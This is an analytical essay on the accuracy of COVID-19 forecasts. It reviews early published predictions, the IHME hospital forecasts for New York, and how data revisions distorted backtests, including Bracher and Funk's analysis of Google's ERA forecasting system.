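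The disagreement comes mostly from the assumptions. In the outbreak that Case and colleagues simulated, infections peak because susceptible people run out, transmission never changes, and the modeller knows the initial number of infectious people and the testing rate. Knowing the testing rate removes the uncertainty about the share of infections reported, which moved the peak by eleven days in the city example. The largest gains for peak timing, a more than 20-fold rise in probability, come by the time the outbreak peaks, when forecasting the peak is of little use. Lockdowns caused most of the early peaks in spring 2020, so the Spanish model is the better guide to that period.

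Passing the peak improved short-term forecasts more than forecasts of when the wave would end. The Spanish fit made on the peak date stayed close to the data for about two weeks, after which the counts departed from its most likely path. A fit made three weeks after the peak still gave a range of about three months for the date when active cases would fall below 1,000.

### One week ahead

Most of these limits are much weaker for forecasts of the next week, which can be good even when the model is badly wrong about the size of the epidemic. In the earlier example of two epidemics with $r = 0.2$, when 1% of the population has caught the virus, the models with $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.25$ differ by only about 2% in their predicted growth in the number of infectious people over the following week. When 5% have caught it, the difference is about 10%. The logistic curve behaves similarly.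 If two fits both have $c = 0.2$, but the final total is 100 times the present count in one and 1,000 times in the other, their predicted totals for next week are within 3% of each other.

Noise and revisions, on the other hand, affect forecasts at every horizon. With a seven-day window, the error factor is 1.7 even for one week's growth. If the last count is 20% too low, a straight line fitted to seven days of log counts lowers the forecast for a week later by 24%, because the undercount reduces both the fitted current level and the slope. With 21 days of data, the same undercount lowers the forecast by 6%.

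Changes in transmission also cause forecast errors, but at short horizons the changes responsible have usually already happened. Because of the delay from infection to hospital admission, a lockdown that began a week before the forecast date will affect next week's admissions but has barely affected the data so far. A model fitted only to past admissions would project the earlier growth to continue, whatever the length of its training window.

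## Early published predictions checked against later counts

Most published predictions of cumulative cases from 2020 were fairly close to the later count, though this was an easy test. Gnanvi and colleagues reviewed 242 modelling studies from January to November 2020 and found 29 that predicted cumulative cases for a future date. Those 29 made 92 predictions, of which 59 were within 20% of the reported total. Predictions were more often too low (57, or 62%) than too high (35).

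The test is easy to pass because errors look small as percentages of a cumulative total. If the total grows by less than 25% before the target date, even a prediction of no new cases is within 20% of the actual total. Gnanvi and colleagues also pooled predictions for all horizons, so a prediction for the next day would count the same as one for the next month.

The stated uncertainty intervals were less reliable. Only 14 studies gave 95% intervals, for a total of 20 predictions, and 15 of those intervals (75%) contained the outcome. If the intervals had been well calibrated and independent, the probability of five or more misses would have been about 0.3%. Some predictions came from the same study, so they weren't fully independent, but the intervals were probably still too narrow.

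Gnanvi and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between model families. Errors varied widely within most families, and the sample was too small to detect a modest difference. For example, only four of the predictions with intervals came from SIR-type models.

Their results on whether more days of data improve accuracy are hard to interpret. For cases, the non-significant relationship mentioned earlier comes from a regression of the ratio of predicted to reported totals on the number of days of data (p = 0.10). For deaths, with just 17 predictions from nine studies, the same ratio fell as the number of days increased (a correlation of −0.56, p = 0.021), which they took to suggest that more data makes predictions more accurate. But the ratio measures whether a prediction is high or low, so a lower ratio is an improvement only for predictions that are too high, and about half of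 the death predictions were already close to the reported total or below it. For cases, large errors in both directions could also cancel out and hide a real benefit from more data.

### How few papers tested their forecasts

In *An evaluation of prospective COVID-19 modelling studies in the USA*, Nixon, Jindal and colleagues (2022) examined how modellers reported and tested their predictions in 136 papers dated March 2020 to August 2021. Most of the papers came from journals in the top tenth of their field, and 17 were preprints by teams in the US forecast hub, so the sample is probably better than the literature as a whole.

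| What Nixon and colleagues counted | Papers | Out of | Share |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| No comparison of forecasts with later data | 16 | 63 short-term papers | 25% |
| Forecasts from a single date only | 39 | 63 short-term papers | 62% |
| No check of the intervals | 41 | 47 papers that tested their forecasts | 87% |
| No comparison with a baseline model | 40 | 47 papers that tested their forecasts | 85% |
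| No numerical uncertainty around predictions | 68 | all 136 papers | 50% |
| No stated limitations | 49 | all 136 papers | 36% |
| Hospitalisations among the targets | 14 | all 136 papers | 10% |

The 25% figure applies only to papers that forecast up to four weeks ahead, because Nixon and colleagues treated longer projections as scenarios and didn't expect them to match the outcome.

The single-date figure seems to me more worrying than the 25%. A model that extends the recent trend will do well in a steady week and badly just before a peak, so readers can't tell from one forecast date whether the model is good or the date was favourable. Cases were a target in 121 papers and hospitalisations in only 14, so this literature contains far less evidence about hospital forecasts.

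Outsiders usually couldn't test the models themselves. In *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021) found 383 published or publicly released models, but only seven met their criteria, which were to cover at least five countries, forecast deaths at least four weeks ahead, receive regular updates and have a public archive of dated past forecasts. The other 376 weren't necessarily inaccurate, since a good model of one country's cases would fail these criteria. But Friedman and colleagues found that the vast majority lacked the dated archive, which is needed to check what a model predicted at the time.

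### Algeria, China and the world total

One of the largest misses in Gnanvi and colleagues' review is a forecast for Algeria by Hamidouche. He used the Alg-COVID-19 model and data from 25 February to 21 March 2020 to predict that the country would pass 1,000 cases on 31 March, 5,000 on 7 April and 10,000 on 11 April. By 11 April, Algeria had reported 1,825 cases.

The forecast was five and a half times too high, but a small error in the growth rate is enough to explain this. If the starting level was right, growth over the 21 days only had to average 0.08 per day less than the model assumed. Gnanvi and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that control measures were the reason, though a change in testing could have produced the same counts.

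In *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) predicted the worldwide total of confirmed cases ten days ahead. They made a new forecast every ten days and posted each one on social media before the outcome was known. They used exponential smoothing, a time-series method that gives recent values more weight, with a trend that multiplied the total by a similar factor each day. The data began on 22 January, so the first forecast used ten daily values.

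| Data up to (2020) | Forecast for | Predicted total | Reported total | Error in the total | Error in new cases |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 31 January | 10 February | 209,000 | 43,000 | +388% | above +388% |
| 10 February | 20 February | 81,000 | 75,000 | +7.7% | about +18% |
| 20 February | 1 March | 83,000 | 88,000 | −6.2% | about −40% |
| 1 March | 11 March | 112,000 | 127,000 | −12.1% | about −40% |

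The last column, calculated from the totals, compares predicted and reported cases within each ten-day period. By this measure, forecasts that look almost perfect missed by about 40%. They still did better than a simple baseline that predicts as many new cases in the next ten days as in the last ten. That baseline would have predicted about two and a half times too many cases for 1 March and only about a third of the actual number for 11 March.

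The forecast for 20 February was close partly by luck. On 13 February the count began to include "clinically diagnosed" patients as well as those with a positive laboratory test, a change that could only add cases. The forecast was already too high, so it would have missed by more under the old definition.

Petropoulos and Makridakis suggest that the first miss arose because governments acted to contain the virus and because the reported counts may have been too low. They had also chosen a model that would tend to overestimate. An additive trend, which grows by a similar amount each day, sometimes scored better on a standard criterion, but they kept a multiplicative trend because they considered underestimating the epidemic more dangerous than overestimating it.

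Their fifth forecast, of 210,000 cases by 21 March, was too low, according to *IJF special section* (2020), their later account of the exercise. In all rounds but one, the outcomes for cases and deaths lay inside the 50% intervals. A sound 50% interval should miss half the time, so theirs were probably too wide. The 90% interval for 1 March was too wide to help planners much, with an upper end of about 600,000, seven times the central forecast.

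The February forecasts also show that a model can predict the next ten days accurately and still mislead about the next two months. Petropoulos and Makridakis write that the slowdown had suggested COVID-19 would cause no serious problems, particularly outside mainland China. Growth in the total was slowing because most cases were in China, and new outbreaks in South Korea, Iran and Italy were still too small to affect it much.

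An SIR-type forecast for China from the same period had a longer horizon and a larger error. *Early Forecasts of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Pathak and Williams, 2022) reports that Anastassopoulou and colleagues used data from Hubei from 11 January to 10 February to predict that China's total could reach 180,000 by 29 February, with a lower bound of 45,000. The world had reported only 88,000 cases by 1 March, so the central forecast was at least double China's reported total, though that total was above the lower bound.

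### Forecasts months ahead

Singh, Rani and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction of the COVID-19 Pandemic for the Top 15 Affected Countries*, fitted ARIMA models to cumulative counts from 21 January to 24 April 2020 and forecast 74 days ahead, to 7 July. They predicted that cases would double in every country except China, Switzerland and Germany.

The forecast was much too low for the United States. The country had nearly a million cases in late April, so doubling meant about two million. *Deep learning via LSTM models for COVID-19 infection forecasting in India* puts the US total above 3.5 million by 14 July. The country was reporting 50,000 or more new cases a day in early July, so the total a week earlier would have been about 3.1 million. Assuming a constant number of new cases a day would have given a closer forecast. The US was reporting about 25,000 cases a day in early May, and 74 days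 at that rate would have brought the total to about 2.8 million.

Singh and colleagues validated their models only with the Akaike information criterion, which Roda and colleagues used to compare SIR with SEIR. Singh's team considered values of about 20, 14 and 16 acceptable for cases, deaths and recoveries, but the criterion has no threshold for an acceptable score. It can only rank models fitted to the same data, and a score of 20 by itself does not show how large the forecast errors were.

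Another ARIMA forecast was too low even at the top of its range. Yousaf and colleagues predicted that Pakistan would have between 5,681 and 33,079 cases by the end of May 2020 (95% interval), but the country reported around 70,000.

Chimmula and Zhang trained an LSTM, the neural network described earlier, on Canadian data up to 31 March 2020 and predicted that the outbreak would end around June. *Early survey with bibliometric analysis on machine learning approaches in controlling COVID-19* lists the network's accuracy as 92.6%, but that figure measures how closely it tracked case counts, not whether it could predict the end of an outbreak three months away. Canada's counts were still rising on 31 March, so the training data contained no decline for the network to learn from.

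By 17 August Canada had 122,392 cumulative cases, and *Model-based forecasting for Canadian COVID-19 data* found no sign that the pandemic would end soon. The review *Application of Artificial Intelligence-Based Regression Methods in the Problem of COVID-19 Spread*, however, calls the prediction accurate for the first wave, a qualification added after the fact. Without a case count that defines the "end", a quiet summer between two waves can be judged either a success or a failure of the prediction.

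Kriston (2020), in *Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth*, ran a much better test. He published forecasts for 251 countries and regions at the start of April, using data up to 29 March, and later checked all of them. His model fits an S-shaped curve to each region's cumulative cases. It assumes that the curves' parameters come from a common distribution, so the estimates for a region with only a few days of data also draw on data from the other regions.

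| Time since the forecast | Typical error factor | Mean absolute percentage error | Regions off by more than a factor of three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two weeks | 2.5 | 109% | 20% |
| One month | 4.0 | 213% | 39% |
| Two months | 7.1 | 425% | 48% |

The typical error factor is Kriston's root mean squared error, converted from logarithms back to ordinary counts. The last column gives the shares of extreme overestimates and underestimates that he reported.

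Kriston calls accuracy very high in nearly all regions after two weeks and still notable in most after two months. The median percentage error stayed below 20% throughout, but it was calculated from signed errors, so forecasts that were too high offset those that were too low. He also reports an $R^2$ of 0.93 after two months, from a regression through zero on the logarithms of the counts. Because those counts ranged from a handful to many thousands across regions, forecasts could score well by getting only the rough order of magnitude right. Nearly half the forecasts were off by more than a factor of three, which would matter more to a hospital manager.

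Among regions with at least 10,000 cases, the largest errors after two months were for Bangladesh, where the count was more than 400 times the forecast, and Belarus, where it was about 110 times the forecast. The largest overestimate was for Austria, where the forecast was four times the count. The 10,000-case threshold favours places where the epidemic outgrew the forecast, so this list exaggerates how much underestimates outweighed overestimates. Kriston attributes the errors to the model's assumption that epidemics are similar and control measures similarly effective everywhere. Austria and Switzerland controlled their first waves unusually well, while growth in India and Bangladesh had slowed little or not at all by June.

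Kriston used absolute errors, so his data, unlike Gnanvi and colleagues' ratio, can be used to test whether forecasts improved with more days of data. Regions with more days of data had smaller errors, and so did regions whose counts had already grown more. The two effects overlap. For a region that had grown from one case to 139, roughly the median, his regression implies that an extra week of data reduced the two-month error factor by about 8%. But the virus had generally reached regions with longer series earlier, so the benefit may come partly from being further along the epidemic curve.

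### New York's hospital beds

In spring 2020 New York prepared for far more patients than arrived. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, quote press reports that Governor Andrew Cuomo had received projections of a need for up to 140,000 hospital beds and up to 40,000 intensive-care beds. On 10 April, when the number of intensive-care beds in use first fell, 18,569 patients were in hospital and 4,908 intensive-care beds were in use, about an eighth of the projected maximums.

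Cuomo described infections as doubling nearly every three days. At that rate, a factor of eight is about nine days of growth, so a model that had growth stopping nine days too late would have been this far off. The figures are hard to score as a forecast because "up to" suggests an upper limit, and Ioannidis and colleagues give no model, target date or interval for them.

The forecasts of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, are easier to check. From 25 March it published daily predictions of intensive-care beds in New York, with 95% intervals, and its work was cited at White House press conferences. Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *A Case Study in Model Failure?*, compared each release with the number of beds in use. The forecasts from 25 to 31 March were much too high. Their intervals for 1 April were 5,000 to 15,000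 beds wide, but none contained the actual number.

From the third week of April to early June, the central predictions were instead too low. In late April, the model predicted that New York would need no intensive-care beds for COVID-19 by mid-May.

The shape of the curve probably contributed. IHME's first model fitted a bell-shaped curve to deaths. Pathak and Williams report that Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) criticised this approach because epidemic curves need not follow a normal distribution and because early data can fit many different curves. They considered such models useful for short-term predictions only. If daily deaths follow

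$$D(t) = D_{\max}\,e^{-(t-\mu)^2/(2s^2)}$$

with a peak on day $\mu$ and a width $s$, their growth rate is $-(t-\mu)/s^2$. It keeps falling after the peak, so the decline gets steeper every day. With $s = 10$ days, for example, deaths 30 days after the peak are at about 1% of their maximum. A wave that instead declines by a steady 5% a day is still at 21%. Once the peak has passed, a bell curve therefore tends to predict that the wave will end too soon.

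IHME's death forecasts for New York had similar problems with uncertainty. Chin and colleagues found that 46% of outcomes lay outside the 95% intervals for forecasts from late March. A revision in early April made the intervals very wide, from about 300 to 2,000 deaths a day, but 26% of outcomes still lay outside them. Another revision in early May narrowed the intervals, and 47% of outcomes lay outside. *Learning as We Go* (2020) found that the problem was widespread, with daily deaths outside the first model's 95% interval in between 51% and 76% of US states.

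Chin and colleagues also checked three other models of New York deaths. Across all four models, only 10.2% of predictions came within 10% of the daily count. This is a harsh standard for noisy data, because if daily counts vary randomly by 20%, even a perfect forecast of the average meets it only about 38% of the time. The models still fell well below 38%. The modellers also used three sources of death counts that often disagreed, and one showed a negative number of deaths for 19 April.

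### Did forecasting fail?

Ioannidis and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 forecasting had largely failed. They blame poor data, the assumption in many models that everyone mixes equally, and the sensitivity of exponential growth to small errors. They add that models built directly on data did badly even when predicting the next day's deaths. They argue that the errors did harm, because hospitals emptied wards for COVID-19 patients who never came and people with heart attacks stayed away.

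Their best evidence on short-term forecasts is the work on IHME and New York deaths, and all three of them are co-authors of Chin and colleagues' study. The rest is largely a list of predictions from the news, and some entries are weaker than they look:

- For Tennessee, they contrast a projected need for 15,500 hospital beds with 1,232. The second number is the same model's revised forecast, not the number of beds that patients used.
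- For Georgia, they count 896 deaths in the month after reopening against a predicted 23,000. The hospital that made the prediction wrote that lifting restrictions gradually over the next month could result in over 23,000 deaths. The month may refer to the lifting of restrictions and not to the deaths.
- They cite an expectation of 100 million US cases within four weeks, from a television interview on 27 March. The speaker assumed that cases would double every four days, which implies a starting point of about 780,000. In Kriston's data no country had more than 140,886 reported cases on 29 March, so the speaker was probably counting all infections.

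An internal US government document from early May projected about 200,000 new cases a day by the end of the month, but the daily count on 31 May was 20,724.

One reply is that such lists are a selected sample. A response on Columbia University's statistics blog makes this point in its title, *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020). Gnanvi and colleagues' review supports it, since 62% of the predictions they reviewed were too low and most were within 20%, whereas the famous misses were mostly far too high. Ioannidis and colleagues themselves suggest, in the August version of their article, that extreme forecasts may be more likely to be published or to spread, which would make the best-known forecasts a poor guide to the rest.

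But selection can't explain the failures in complete sets of forecasts. Kriston checked every region he had forecast, and nearly half of the two-month forecasts were off by more than a factor of three. Chin and colleagues checked every IHME release for New York. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* provides similar later evidence for cases, with about two-thirds of the models that CDC listed failing to beat a forecast of no change.

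Modellers also reply that many of the alarming numbers were scenarios. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* argues that the "mountains of deaths" came from calculations that assumed no intervention, which modellers often use as a worst case. This may well be true of the 140,000 beds, but not of Hamidouche's dated totals for Algeria, the end of Canada's outbreak or IHME's daily bed counts, which were all predictions of what would happen.

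Forecasters can also too easily claim after a miss that they had only offered a scenario, because any forecast becomes a scenario if its author may add the condition later. Petropoulos and Makridakis called their work "a real, live forecasting exercise", yet after the first miss they wrote that the forecast would have been good under "business-as-usual". In many papers the distinction was unclear from the start. Nixon and colleagues had to sort their 136 papers by horizon because the papers used "forecast" and "projection" so inconsistently.

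A third reply is that a frightening forecast can make people stay at home and so prevent the outcome it predicted. Gnanvi and colleagues also make this point, and note that a useful warning can later look like an overestimate. Ioannidis and colleagues call it a "slippery, defensive path" to credit lockdowns with the whole gap between predictions and outcomes.

The delay between infection and hospital admission can partly test whether forecasts proved too high because people reacted to them. Someone who caught the virus on 25 March would typically have entered hospital around 5 April, so reactions to IHME's forecasts of 25 to 31 March can't explain why those forecasts were too high for 1 April. The explanation is more plausible for the 140,000 beds and for Algeria, where three weeks passed between the last data and the target date. Even there, the evidence suggests at most that behaviour or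 policy changed, and governments had many reasons to act besides a particular forecast. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy*, also identify policy changes as a source of forecast error.

People's reactions to a warning also can't explain forecasts that were too low, because those reactions reduce the count. Forecasts were too low for Pakistan's 70,000 cases, the US total in July and the intensive-care beds that New York still needed in mid-May.

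Part of the dispute is about which errors matter more. Petropoulos and Makridakis deliberately leaned towards high forecasts. As an example of the harm this can do, Chin and colleagues cite New York, where hospitals discharged over 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes under a directive of 25 March because officials expected to run out of beds. A forecaster who deliberately raises the number decides for officials, without telling them, which error to risk. Forecasts with intervals that reflected the real uncertainty would have let officials choose, but few early papers included them.

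Ioannidis and colleagues want epidemic forecasting to continue, despite titling their article "Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed". Chin and colleagues recommend testing models in real time before officials receive the results, and fixing the tests in advance as in a clinical trial.

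## How revised counts changed forecasts and their apparent accuracy

Revisions can harm forecasting in two ways. If the latest counts are wrong on the forecast date, the model starts from the wrong level and officials get a worse forecast. If a researcher later backtests the model on corrected counts, the model uses information that nobody had at the time, so it looks more accurate than it would have been in use.

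The remedies differ too. A good estimate of the missing reports helps when making a forecast, while an archive of past versions of the data only lets a backtest use the data forecasters had at the time. Checks of predictions published during the epidemic, such as Kriston's, avoid the backtesting problem because the modellers had only the data then available. But these checks can't show how much of the forecast error came from the data and how much from the model.

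### Late reports, backlogs and new definitions

Insurance claims are an extreme case of late reporting, because a claim can reach the database long after the visit to the doctor. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (Tang, Rumack and colleagues, 2025) reports that COVID-19 claim counts for visits on 1 August 2021 took more than 180 days to settle in most US states. Confirmed cases in Massachusetts came in much faster, with over 90% of a day's cases reported within a week.

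Slow data can still be useful if the delays are stable. The share of claims that arrives by a given day depends partly on the weekday and the week of the month, and a model can learn both patterns. But Tang and colleagues also found that the pattern of delays changed when the epidemic was at or near its peak.

Late reports always raise a count, but they can move a percentage either way, because the numerator and the denominator fill in at different speeds. Flu forecasters knew this before the pandemic. In *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018) found that first reports of the share of US doctor visits for flu-like illness tended to be too low early in the season and too high towards its end. They warned that this could lead a model to predict a peak that was too low and too late, and then an epidemic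 that lasted too long. They also advised researchers to backtest on the data available at the time of each forecast.

Whether late reports create a false decline depends on how the agency dates its cases. If it uses the test date or symptom onset, counts for the latest days are always incomplete. If it uses the announcement date, a late report counts towards a later day and earlier counts don't need to be filled in, but the counts lag behind the epidemic. With growth of 0.2 per day and a constant five-day delay, the announced count is only 37% of what it would be without the delay, though its growth rate is correct.

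Backlogs are less predictable, as the earlier comparison of insurance claims and case counts showed. McDonald and colleagues give an example of an erratic correction. In the data available on 28 September 2020, the average case rate for the region around Charlotte, North Carolina, spiked at the end of the series. The spike was still there in the 5 and 12 October versions, but a major correction on 19 October reduced it and changed earlier values as well. Forecasters would therefore have seen the rise for three weeks before it was corrected. McDonald and colleagues don't say whether the correction was due to a cleared backlog, a new case definition or something else.

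A spike can bias the fitted growth rate upward at first and downward later. Suppose a backlog doubles the count on the last day of a seven-day window. That day has a weight of 3/28 in the fitted slope, so the growth rate is too high by $3\ln 2/28 = 0.074$ per day. Six days later, the spike is the oldest day in the window, and the growth rate is too low by the same amount.

A change in case definition is a different problem, because the earlier counts may never be revised. China had issued seven editions of its diagnostic criteria by the end of March 2020, according to *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media to Predict COVID-19*. The fifth edition came out on 4 February, and Hubei province began to apply it on 12 February, when it started counting clinically diagnosed patients. The change added more than 15,000 cases in one day, according to *Review of Burden, Clinical Definitions,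 and Management of COVID-19 Cases*. That is nearly half of the 32,000 cases added worldwide between 10 and 20 February.

The jump probably also included a backlog. *Control strategies against COVID-19 in China* describes the new rule as a way to clear patients still waiting for tests. It adds that earlier modelling studies usually ended their data before 13 February, which avoids the problem but leaves the later weeks unstudied. Its model includes those weeks by setting the reporting rate for Wuhan to 100% on that day. This is a reasonable adjustment in hindsight, but a forecaster on 11 February couldn't have known how large the jump would be.

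*Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media* treats the other editions as minor, partly because no abrupt change in the counts followed their release. But if doctors adopt a new definition gradually, its effect can look like epidemic growth. If the share of infections counted doubles over a week as a result, this adds 0.10 per day to the growth rate of reported cases without a visible jump. Unless the agency recounts old cases under the new definition, even the finalised series mixes two definitions.

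Late reporting is therefore the only one of these problems that a model can reliably learn to correct from past revisions. A modeller may know the date of a definition change in advance, as with the eight days' notice in Hubei, but not its size. Many series combine regular and irregular revisions. Delphi's notes on US hospital admissions describe substantial under-reporting that is mostly systematic within each location. A few places, including Arizona, Minnesota and New Hampshire, also had unusual corrections. Delphi suggests an alert for likely reporting errors in these cases, since a standard adjustment wouldn't catch them.

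### The same models on vintage and finalised data

McDonald and colleagues measured the effect of revisions by running the same models twice, once using only the data available on each forecast date and once using finalised data. Each day from 9 June to 31 December 2020, they forecast the seven-day average of new cases per 100,000 people, 7 to 21 days ahead, in 306 US hospital referral regions. These regions are groups of counties served by the same hospital system.

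They tested six models. The simplest used only past case rates, and each of the others added one data source. Three of the added sources came from insurance claims.

| Data source | Delay before first release | Later revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cases (in every model) | 1 day | Frequent and erratic |
| Insurance claims (three series) | 3–5 days | Large but fairly regular |
| Facebook survey on illness in the community | 2 days | Rare |
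| Google searches for loss of smell or taste | At least a week in 2020 | None expected |

Every model's WIS was at least 8% worse on vintage data than on finalised data at a seven-day horizon, according to *Supplementary Information for Can Auxiliary Indicators Improve COVID-19 Forecasting and Hotspot Prediction?* The gap shrank at longer horizons. McDonald and colleagues say this is because longer-range forecasts rely less on the latest counts. The largest differences were around 10%.

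A forecaster working in 2020 would have done at least 8% worse than with perfect data, and a researcher who backtested the same model on finalised data would have overstated its accuracy by the same margin. This is substantial, because on vintage data the best models beat the flat-line baseline by only about 20% at short horizons and about 10% at the longest.

Revisions to the case counts alone were enough to produce a gap of this size. The model with Google searches used the same search data in both runs, so only the case counts differed, and it too was at least 8% worse at seven days. (This also means that its "vintage" run had an unfair advantage, because it used search data with no delay. McDonald and colleagues defend the choice on the ground that the delay was avoidable in principle.)

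The choice between finalised and vintage data also affected which model looked best. Two of the claims series measured nearly the same share of doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms, but came from different companies. With finalised data, the models using these two series performed about equally well. With vintage data, the model using Change Healthcare claims did clearly worse than the other, and no better than the model that used cases alone. A team that backtested on finalised data would have concluded that the Change Healthcare series was well worth adding, but would have gained almost nothing from it in practice.

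A few large errors seem to account for much of that loss. When McDonald and colleagues averaged the scores with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very bad forecasts, the model with Change Healthcare data again beat the model without it. Revisions may therefore have left most of its forecasts fairly sound but made some too inaccurate to rely on.

McDonald and colleagues also tested the models on predicting hotspots, places where cases would rise by at least 25% in a week. The other symptom-based claims series was least affected by revisions when the models forecast case rates, but among the worst affected when they predicted hotspots. This difference makes it hard to correct a backtest run on finalised data by subtracting a fixed 8%.

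The figure probably understates the problem for many early forecasts. Pooling protected McDonald and colleagues' models from errors in any one place. Many early models, though, covered a single country and a short window, so three incomplete days could make a growing epidemic appear to shrink. A model fitted to cases dated by announcement might have been less affected, since it would have had no incomplete days.

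### Google's 11% gain

A more recent dispute shows how easily revised data can distort a backtest, even in a prominent study. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) describes a Google system called ERA (Empirical Research Assistance). ERA uses a language model to write forecasting programs, scores them on past data, and uses a search procedure to choose which ones the language model should rewrite next.

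One test of ERA used US hospital admissions for COVID-19 in the 2024/25 season. For each period, ERA searched for a program that did well over the preceding six weeks and used it to forecast admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. Its average WIS was 25.9, against 29.1 for the CDC forecast hub's ensemble, an improvement of 11%. The ensemble is a demanding comparison because it combines the forecasts of many expert teams.

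But the hub's teams submitted their forecasts during the season, using the counts available at the time, while ERA used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025. Suppose a state first reports 60 admissions for a week and later revises the number to 100, and 105 patients are admitted the following week. A team that applies persistence to the first report predicts 60 and misses by 45. The same rule applied to the revised count predicts 100 and misses by only 5, because it uses a number that wasn't available when the team made its forecast.

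Finalised data may also have affected which programs ERA chose. ERA's search scored programs on finalised data, where a program that takes the latest count at face value will score well. In real use, the program might need to discount that count, but the search did little to reward this.

In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) obtained Google's forecasts and sorted them by how much the last available count later changed. A relative weighted interval score (WIS) below 1 means Google's forecasts scored better than the ensemble's.

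| Later change in the last available count | Share of forecasts | Relative WIS |
|---|---:|---:|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| Over 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

Google had no advantage where the last count barely changed, but its score was 31% better where the count changed by more than a quarter. The results are similar when revisions are sorted by absolute size, with a relative WIS of 1.01 where the count changed by at most one admission and 0.81 where it changed by more than 25.

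A small share of the forecasts accounted for a large part of the gain. Bracher and Funk selected the nine combinations of state and week with the largest absolute revisions, out of 1,430. In those nine, Google's average score was 88 and the ensemble's was 189. The average difference of 101 points adds up to 909 points, or about 20% of the total gap across the season. The forecasts dated 28 December 2024, when holidays had disrupted reporting, accounted for 28% of the gap.

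Bracher and Funk conclude that leaked information explains virtually the entire gain. The first row of the table is strong evidence for this, but the middle rows are less clear. Google still has a 7% advantage when forecasts with revisions over 25% are excluded. Some of that advantage could be real skill, and some could come from revisions to older counts or from using finalised data to choose programs, neither of which the table shows. Large revisions may also coincide with turbulent weeks, when a better model would gain most anyway. Rerunning ERA on the vintages would test the conclusion directly, but Bracher and Funk analysed only the forecasts that Google had already made.

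Even so, the original 11% doesn't show how well ERA would have performed in use. Google's accounts of the test are inconsistent. Aygün and colleagues call it "rigorous", and in a supplementary caption they attribute the gains to better prediction "rather than statistical artifacts". In their methods section, however, they say that they used the later data for the whole season, "thus ignoring potential differences in data available at the date of forecast". In an April post, Google Research (2026) said more modestly that ERA could "match or outperform" existing tools in retrospect.

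Bracher and Funk don't dispute the method, and they consider it impressive that an automated system matched the ensemble at all. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a revised version of the system later did well in live forecasts for 2025/26. That result doesn't support the earlier figure, because the revised version combined several programs where the original had selected one, and the season was different.

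Bracher and Funk write that studies using hub archives regularly fail to reconstruct the data available when the forecasts were made, and that many researchers mention their use of finalised data only as a limitation. In ERA's case, the effect of using finalised data was large enough to account for much or all of the main result.

### Correcting the counts, and correcting the forecasts

Tang and colleagues built a nowcasting tool, Delphi-RF, that predicts a range of final values for each recent day from the counts reported so far. It accounts for the weekday, the week of the month, the recent level of disease and how much the counts for nearby days have already changed. It also gives more weight to past periods when the epidemic was at a similar level and moving in a similar direction.

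Tang and colleagues treated the count as final after 14 days for Massachusetts cases, 45 days for antigen tests and 60 days for insurance claims. Waiting longer would have brought these values closer to the truth, but they would then have had to train the tool on older reporting patterns.

The next table shows the typical error factor before and after correction. A factor of 1.13 means an error of about 13%. The last two columns differ in how many days of past revisions the tool learned from.

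| Series and age of the latest figure | Uncorrected | Corrected, 180 days | Corrected, 365 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Massachusetts cases, 1 day old | 13 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| COVID-19 insurance claims, 14 days old | 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| COVID-19 share of insurance claims, same day | 1.57 | 1.17 | 1.15 |
| Share of antigen tests positive, same day | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1.06 |

The improvement in the first row is so large mainly because a one-day-old count in Massachusetts was nearly useless by itself. Most of the missing cases arrived within days, and the correction helped most in the first four. It helped for longer with claims, because the uncorrected counts were still off by about 20% after two weeks.

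Speed also matters if a health agency wants to correct many series every day. Delphi-RF was about as accurate as the Epinowcast package on daily COVID-19 data. Training Delphi-RF on insurance claims took about 24 seconds per state, while Epinowcast took about 40 minutes per state and report date.

The correction worked worst during the Omicron wave, from November 2021 to February 2022, when reporting patterns changed abruptly and accuracy was most valuable. The tool can be trained only on days whose final counts are already known, so with a 60-day target its newest training example is two months old. Tang and colleagues suggest adding an alarm that detects when early revisions no longer look like past ones, which could warn users that the estimate may be unreliable but wouldn't improve it.

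These results measure errors in the estimated counts, not in forecasts made from them. With the persistence baseline, a starting count that is 13% too low lowers the forecast by 13%. With a fitted growth rate, the effect also depends on the training window and on whether several days are wrong in the same direction. How much Delphi-RF would improve a forecast for next week is therefore still unknown.

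Kamarthi, Rodríguez and Prakash (2021), in *Back2Future*, tested forecasts directly, though of deaths rather than cases or hospitalisations. Their tool corrects a model's forecasts without changing the model. They collected the versions of 21 data series available each week from April 2020 for the 50 US states, including deaths, hospital data, tests and people's movements. One neural network learns how the series change after publication and links those with similar revision histories. Another learns how the model's past predictions compared with the first and later death counts. The tool then multiplies the new forecast by a number between 0 and 2.

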